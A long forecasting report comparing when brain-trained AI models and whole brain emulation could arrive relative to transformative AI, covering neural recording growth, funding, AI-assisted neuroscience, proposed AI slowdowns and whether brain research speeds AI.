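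After four years, developers no longer follow the rule closely. They often train a smaller model on many more tokens, because it is cheaper to run afterwards. With 200 tokens per parameter, the brain-trained model would need only about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. A laboratory short of data could instead go over the same recordings several times, and ten passes would raise the total to 10<sup>19</sup>. The rule also leaves out the compute developers spend on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. None of these changes comes close to closing the gap, which is a factor of hundreds of millions.

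A laboratory would need 41 trillion tokens to justify a training run as large as Grok 4's. At 50 tokens per second, that is 227 million hours of neural recordings. The high projection for human implants has 15,000 people recording four hours a day in 2035, or about 22 million hours a year. By then, conventional training runs will probably be far larger than Grok 4's. The compute that a dataset justifies rises with the square of its size, so recording hours would have to double every ten months to keep up with training compute that grows fivefold a year, but they double only once a year even in the high projection.

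When a brain-trained model arrives therefore depends on how fast neural recording grows. More chips alone can't make it arrive sooner, though conventional AI benefits from the extra compute.

### Years to a whole-brain recording

The most demanding goal, recording every neuron in a human brain, requires 1.72 × 10<sup>13</sup> samples per second. That is 19.7 doublings above the higher estimate for today's best mouse recording, 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> samples per second.

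The table converts the remaining doublings into years from the end of 2026, with the year of arrival in brackets. The doubling times of 7.4, 5.2 and 3.6 years are estimates for electrodes, 2.6 years is the approximate doubling time of recording bandwidth since 2008, and two years is a rounded figure for calcium imaging. The last column shows the result if neural recording suddenly grew as fast as training compute. The implant row assumes 1,000 neurons at 200 samples per second.

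| From | To | Doublings | 7.4 years | 5.2 years | 3.6 years | 2.6 years | 2 years | 5.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best mouse recording | Whole mouse brain | 9.5 | 70 (2096) | 49 (2076) | 34 (2061) | 25 (2051) | 19 (2045) | 4 (2031) |
| Best mouse recording | Whole human brain | 19.7 | 146 (2172) | 103 (2129) | 71 (2097) | 51 (2078) | 39 (2066) | 8.5 (2035) |
| Human implant | Whole human brain | 26.4 | 195 (2222) | 137 (2164) | 95 (2121) | 69 (2095) | 53 (2079) | 11 (2038) |

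Only some combinations are realistic. The mouse record was made by calcium imaging with a microscope, so the two-year doubling time suits it best and gives 2066 for a recording on the scale of a human brain. Calcium imaging doesn't yet work in people, but implants do, and for them the electrode doubling time of 5.2 years gives 2164.

The starting point is also generous, since it would be ten times lower at the frame rate of the 2021 recording. The lower starting point adds 3.3 doublings, which moves the date from 2066 to 2073 if each doubling takes two years, and from 2129 to 2146 if each takes 5.2 years.

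To get from the mouse record to the human goal by the end of 2030, neural recording would have to double every 2.4 months, more than twice as fast as training compute. Even if it grew at the pace of training compute, it would reach the goal in 2035, well after the dates in the November forecasts for AI.

The later AI forecasts leave more time for neural recording to advance before AGI. The expert panel's figures imply about a 40% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2065. In those cases, a complete recording in 2066 could come first, but only if the imaging trend continued for 39 years and somehow carried over to the whole human brain.

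Whole brain emulation from preserved tissue has a better chance of arriving before AGI, because it doesn't need such a recording. If it arrived in the late 2040s, as Schons estimates, it would have a slightly better than even chance of coming first on the panel's figures, but would come about 20 years after AGI on the November forecasts.

### The two easier data targets

The rough estimate based on models of vision is that recording samples of neurons from many people would take between 1 million and 17 billion neuron-hours. Neuralink's users may already have passed the low end. Implants would add 17 billion neuron-hours by late 2032 in the high projection, and by about 2040 in the low projection if its growth rates continued beyond 2035.

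Whether neural data reaches this target before transformative AI arrives depends on which AI forecast is right. If AI surpasses top experts in 2028, even the high projection reaches the target four years too late. If the panel's median of 2050 is right, both projections reach the high estimate with at least ten years left to build and test a model.

Counting neuron-hours makes this target look closer than it is, though, because nearly all of Neuralink's recordings come from one small area of the brain. Actually meeting it depends on surgeons placing implants in many other regions, and neither projection models when that will happen.

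Adjusting an existing language model needs far less data, and some fMRI projects have already recorded people for tens of hours each. Compute is not an obstacle either, since training a trillion-parameter model on all 1.8 billion tokens in the earlier example would take about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or less than eight hours on a thousand H100s.

This is the only one of the three targets that laboratories could meet before 2028. The Stanford dataset is not due until around 2031, so an early attempt would have to use existing recordings or ones that a smaller project could collect in a year. Such a project would need only a few volunteers, but it is unknown whether their recordings would be more useful than their answers.

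## Whether money, automated neuroscience or a slowdown could change the order

All these dates depend on brain research continuing to grow at roughly its present pace and on nobody slowing AI development. A large increase in funding, AI that does most of the neuroscience, or a deliberate slowdown of AI development could change which date comes first.

### What money can and can't speed up

Fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the field's funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, and assumes a total of about $100 million over three years, or about $33 million a year. AI gets hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Even $200 billion would be about 6,000 times as much as brain emulation's yearly average.

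Brain implants attract more money. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) covers 31 companies that have raised a total of $4.32 billion, including $1.24 billion for Neuralink. But these companies are developing medical devices, and their spending helps build a brain model only if it also produces usable recordings.

The case for a crash programme is that emulation would cost little compared with AI. On Schons's estimates, the first fly, mouse and human emulations would together cost tens of billions of dollars. For comparison, $30 billion would be about 3% of what the AI industry may spend on chips and data centres in 2027. The researcher known as davidad presented a plan for such a programme at the 2023 workshop. Sandberg and others debated it in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*. The debate's organiser thought the plan was "huge if true" but found that few people knew about it.

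Money helps most when laboratories can split the work across many machines, as they can when imaging preserved tissue. The 2026 post estimates that imaging a human brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. Expansion microscopy with much faster optics might take 16,000 microscope-years and cost $4 billion. A project could then finish in one year with 16,000 microscopes or in three months with 64,000, although the chemical preparation would still take several weeks.

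Proofreading can be split among many people too, but no budget could pay enough of them to cover a whole human brain. Experts spent 3.5 hours per neuron on one cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 150 million person-years of full-time work, so the project would depend on better software.

Other steps have to happen in sequence. Researchers need a working model of a fly or fish to learn what data a mouse model requires, and a working mouse model before they risk an expensive human scan. Money can buy more animals and experiments at each stage, but researchers still have to wait for the experiments to finish. New staff also need years of training. For these reasons, according to the post, extra funding would probably have almost no useful effect if human-level AI arrives within five years.

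Surgery and clinical trials are just as hard to speed up. Neuralink raised $650 million in June 2025, but it doesn't seem to have implanted people any faster since then. More money doesn't shorten the time a trial has to follow its participants to show that the device is safe.

Scanning volunteers from outside the skull is much easier to expand. If one scanner runs for 2,000 hours a year, collecting the Stanford project's 14,000 hours takes seven years. Ten scanners would take about eight and a half months. Money could therefore make a real difference to attempts to adjust a language model with brain scans, if the scans turn out to be useful.

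Schons's figures suggest that ample funding could make full emulation possible about ten years before the date he gives. He expects a good fly or fish model in 2029 at the earliest, and thinks laboratories could now map a mouse brain in about five years. A human emulation has to come after both, so even a project that never waited for funds would probably not finish before the late 2030s. This date is a rough guess. It would be earlier than the expert panel's median for AGI, but about ten years later than the November forecasts.

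### A human emulation with superintelligent help

AI could supply a large number of skilled researchers, which money can't buy quickly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers the extreme case, in which superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, helps develop a human emulation, and asks how long that would take. It assumes that tracing and proofreading become almost free, and that the AI designs experiments much better than people do.

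The project would still need a scan of a particular brain and the rules by which its neurons respond and change. The rules are the bigger unknown. Like the fly simulations, most existing models can't learn. According to the post, a human emulation of this kind would probably behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

To find out how neural connections change over hours and days, researchers could grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, and then destroy them to measure the changes. Nobody knows how many measurements the project would need, but a million would cost roughly $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

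| Step | Time with superintelligent help | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the rules for neurons | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature, and the work needs 2 to 4 batches |
| Testing the method on mice | 2 to 4 months | Each round of scanning and checking takes weeks to months |
| Preparing and scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Chemistry and the number of microscopes |
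| All steps in sequence | 7 to 20 months | |

The post estimates the total as about six months at the very optimistic end, but says it "could easily take" more than twelve. The low ends of its ranges add up to slightly more than six months.

The supply of microscopes is one of the weaker assumptions. Manufacturers make only a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant types a year. The post assumes that factories can build the rest during other work, without delaying the project. But in its fastest case, the human scan starts five months after the project does. Scanning a brain in three months would require factories to produce 64,000 microscopes in those five months.

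The figure of 16,000 microscope-years also depends on a combination of speed and detail that nobody has demonstrated. The fast optics it is based on don't yet show enough detail to trace every connection. Microscopes that do are 56 times slower and would need about 900,000 microscope-years.

Even with better optics, the estimate covers only one round of staining, which labels four to six kinds of protein. Labelling 20 kinds would take about four rounds, or 64,000 microscope-years. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels, more than current staining methods can provide.

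Some of the assumptions may instead be too pessimistic. A detailed scan of a human brain would produce about 10<sup>21</sup> bytes of images, but the wiring they reveal would fit into about 2 petabytes, some 500,000 times less. A method that measured only the wiring could be much faster. The post's author doubts that even a superintelligence could find one, but says they haven't looked very hard. The author worked out many of the figures with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and calls them rough.

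Schons is more doubtful about what AI can do for the field. He expects it to speed up some steps enormously, but not the project as a whole, because the work involves dozens of steps that depend on one another, and chemistry and physics determine how long many of them take. A simple formula shows the effect:

time remaining = original time × (physical share + digital share / speed-up)

Suppose 20 years of work remain, half of it physical, and AI makes the digital half ten times faster. The project then takes 20 × (0.5 + 0.05) = 11 years. If AI made the digital half instantaneous, the project would still take ten. To finish in one year, which the post describes as possible, physical work could make up no more than 5% of the total. More machines could shorten some of the physical work, but not steps such as waiting for neurons to mature. A few years therefore seems more realistic than one,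 even with very capable AI.

### Why this help comes too late, and what emulations could still do

AI that could run a human brain emulation project would already count as transformative AI. It would probably also transform AI research before neuroscience, because AI experiments run on computers and give quick results. The emulation would then arrive a year or more after the AI systems it was supposed to precede.

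Weaker AI can help neuroscience sooner. PATHFINDER has already reduced the work of proofreading, and better tools could bring Schons's dates forward. But the progress that produces those tools also brings the AI date forward, so they help the neural route catch up only if they save neuroscience more time than they save AI research.

Low-fidelity emulation is the best candidate for that, because its physical step can be short. A volunteer who spends four hours a day in a scanner would complete 100 hours of scanning in 25 days. AI could then do much of the programming and analysis. Faster analysis would let researchers find out within months whether the scans are informative, though it can't make them informative.

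A full emulation that arrived after transformative AI would be very expensive to run. The post estimates that it would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, because the state of 170 trillion connections has to fit in their memory. At 20,000 chips and $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $40,000 an hour and could think at up to five times human speed. The equivalent of an hour of human thinking would therefore cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much as a professional who charges $200 an hour.

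If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every 1.7 years, that gap would close in 9 to 13 years. Conventional AI would get cheaper over the same period, so people would still have no economic reason to use emulations for ordinary work.

Emulations would have to provide something valuable that only a copy of a person could. One idea is to run many copies of someone people trust. Another is to make an emulation gradually more intelligent until it becomes a superintelligence with human values. The post rejects both for the period when AI first surpasses people. Drugs and small genetic differences can change someone's personality, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules might behave like someone who was drunk or insane. Increasing its intelligence would be a much larger change than any drug makes.

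Researchers could also study an emulation as a working example of human values. The post argues that they can interview living people, and that language models already contain much information about what people value. This objection is strong when time is short but matters less over decades. The post deliberately leaves out longer-term uses, such as helping society think through what it wants. Schons now values emulation mainly for science, including experiments on mental illness that researchers could run on a model before trying them on people. None of these uses requires emulation to arrive before transformative AI.

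### How long a slowdown would have to last

A slowdown could let the neural route come first without any breakthrough in neuroscience. The delay required is the time between when transformative AI would otherwise arrive and when the neural milestone is reached. The table uses AI arrival dates of 2028 (in line with the November forecasts), 2035 and 2050 (the expert panel's median).

| Neural milestone | Date | Delay if AI was due in 2028 | Delay if AI was due in 2035 | Delay if AI was due in 2050 |
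|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 billion neuron-hours from implants, high projection | 2032 | 4 years | None | None |
| 17 billion neuron-hours from implants, low projection | 2040 | 12 years | 5 years | None |
| Human emulation, Schons | About 2048 | 20 years | 13 years | None |
| Human emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom | By about 2050 | 22 years | 15 years | None |
| Human emulation, Sandberg's median | 2064 | 36 years | 29 years | 14 years |
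| Whole human brain recording, imaging trend | 2066 | 38 years | 31 years | 16 years |
| Human emulation, Schons's latest date | About 2098 | 70 years | 63 years | 48 years |

McIntyre's forecast of 2028 would require no delay, but it isn't credible. The other figures are minimums because they include no time to test an emulation or use it. They also depend on brain research continuing normally while AI development is delayed.

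The delays that companies have adopted so far are much shorter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate by forecasters at the AI Futures Project that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is probably so small because other research can continue during the delay.

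Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests both waits in the AI Futures Project's model. It finds that even the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep working with the previous frontier model, which is only slightly worse.

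A stricter proposal limits how companies use their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move most of their computing power from making AI more capable to serving customers and safety research. Companies would report how they divide their computing power, and independent auditors would check the reports. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping the share used to make AI more capable at 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year.

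In July the AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan would slow research, require more openness from AI companies, and spread power among more companies and countries.

| Measure | Status | Estimated delay | Share of a 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | In effect at Anthropic | 2 to 3 days | 0.03% |
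| 14-day wait before using new models for research | Anthropic's commitment | 37 days | 0.5% |
| 60-day wait before using new models for research | Proposal | 126 days | 1.7% |
| 15% cap on compute for improving capabilities | Proposal | About 1 year | 5% |
| Superintelligence delayed until 2040 | Proposal | 12 years, if otherwise due in 2028 | 60% |

The estimates are for slightly different milestones, but they differ by too much for that to matter. If AI was due in 2028, only the 2040 plan would allow enough time for any of the milestones in the earlier table. It would give implants time to collect the 17 billion neuron-hours, even on the low projection, but barely any time to build a model from them. It would still end about eight years before Schons's date for a human emulation.

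OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go past a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider the idea worthwhile but weaker than other proposals, partly because developers could game the measure.

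Competition makes long delays difficult. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the United States slowed down, it would lose that lead long before anyone finished an emulation. Lifland argues that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

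A long pause would also have to be very stable. If an agreement has the same chance of collapsing each year, that chance must be no more than 3.4% for the agreement to have at least even odds of lasting 20 years.

A pause could be much shorter if it began after AI could automate neuroscience but before it became superintelligent. It would have to last only as long as the AI-assisted emulation project, perhaps one to several years. This is the most plausible way for a slowdown to put emulation ahead of superintelligence. But people would have to rely on advanced AI to build the emulation correctly, when they wanted an emulation because they doubted they could trust such AI.

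*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates what money spent now would be worth in such a world. It expects $100 million to bring emulation forward by only about 0.3 months, because advanced AI would soon surpass most of the earlier work. That head start matters only if the moratorium would otherwise collapse just before the emulation was ready:

probability = *e*<sup>−*hT*</sup> × *h* × *Δ*

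Here *h* is the chance of collapse each month, *T* is the time needed to build the emulation, and *Δ* is the time saved. With *T* at 12 months and *Δ* at 0.3, the probability peaks at 0.9% when the moratorium is expected to last 12 months. The post lowers this to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

It then multiplies by a 10% chance that emulations would be useful, a 10% chance of a moratorium in that case, and a ten-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if everything works. By this estimate, $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million. All three factors are guesses, and tripling each would make the result 27 times larger, but making up for the tiny amount of time saved would take a much larger correction.

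### Whether brain research would speed up AI

Spending more on brain research could also bring transformative AI closer, because AI companies could use partial emulations. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a partial copy might capture something that makes human brains powerful, such as how they learn, without the motives that make people trustworthy. On this view, solving between 5% and 95% of the problem does harm, and only solving nearly all of it does good.

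Secrecy might prevent this, but the essay argues that a project large enough to succeed could not plausibly keep its methods from spreading. Researchers also could not copy the brain without understanding it, because every practical plan saves effort by modelling some parts and using machine learning to fill in what the data leave out. The more a plan relies on machine learning, the less reason there is to expect the result to have human motives. This objection is especially serious for low-fidelity emulation, which relies on machine learning for everything.

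Some investors hope to turn brain research into better AI. Flourish, a startup aiming to develop brain-inspired AI models that use far less power than today's, raised $500 million in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). That is about fifteen times what brain emulation research receives in a year. If Flourish succeeds, ideas from neuroscience will have helped conventional AI before anyone has emulated a mouse brain.

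Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, agrees that a project aimed at full emulation would probably do harm, but he defends connectomics, the mapping of brain wiring. In his view, the cortex and a few other regions run large, fairly uniform learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised circuits for innate drives, including the social instincts behind compassion. AI developers would gain most from understanding the learning algorithms, while safety researchers would gain most from understanding the drives.

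A map of the cortex mostly shows what an animal has learned and, like the finished parameters of an AI model, reveals little about how the learning happened. Byrnes therefore expects the map to help AI developers only slightly. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, however, the wiring would show researchers which of many small circuits to study. He also thinks finished maps would make emulation possible sooner once scientists understood the brain's algorithms.

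The essay's author has some sympathy for this argument but doubts that anyone can reliably tell safe research from dangerous research in advance. The author and Byrnes also disagree about priorities, since Byrnes will accept a small risk of speeding up AI for a better chance of making it safe. Byrnes's distinction is still useful because it suggests that the danger comes mainly from discovering how brains learn, which a full emulation requires and a wiring map alone does not provide.

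Byrnes is also less worried about low-fidelity emulations that can't work out anything new, because language models already reproduce much of what people know. However, if brain recordings can give AI models human abilities they lack, as *Cognitive Dark Matter* proposes, AI companies could use the same recordings to make their own models more capable.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers the effect on AI negligible. It attributes about 3% of AI progress to neuroscience, and assumes that an extra $100 million would equal about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant research:

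0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days = 0.8 days

An investment of $100 million would bring AI forward by about a day (range 0.2 to 4 days) and, by the post's estimates, emulation by about nine days. The AI estimate assumes spending of $1 billion to $2 billion a year, although the post elsewhere puts all basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion. Using the lower figure raises the estimate to 2.2 days.

The calculation doesn't fully answer the argument that emulation research is harmful, because it relies mostly on how much neuroscience has helped AI in the past. The essay attributes that modest contribution to nobody having come close to emulating a brain, so a project that did come close could help AI much more than the historical average suggests.

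The effect also grows with the budget. If it grows in proportion, a $30 billion crash programme would bring AI forward by seven or eight months. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, very little of that money will have had time to have any effect. The risk is greatest if AI takes decades, which is also when a crash programme would be most likely to finish first.
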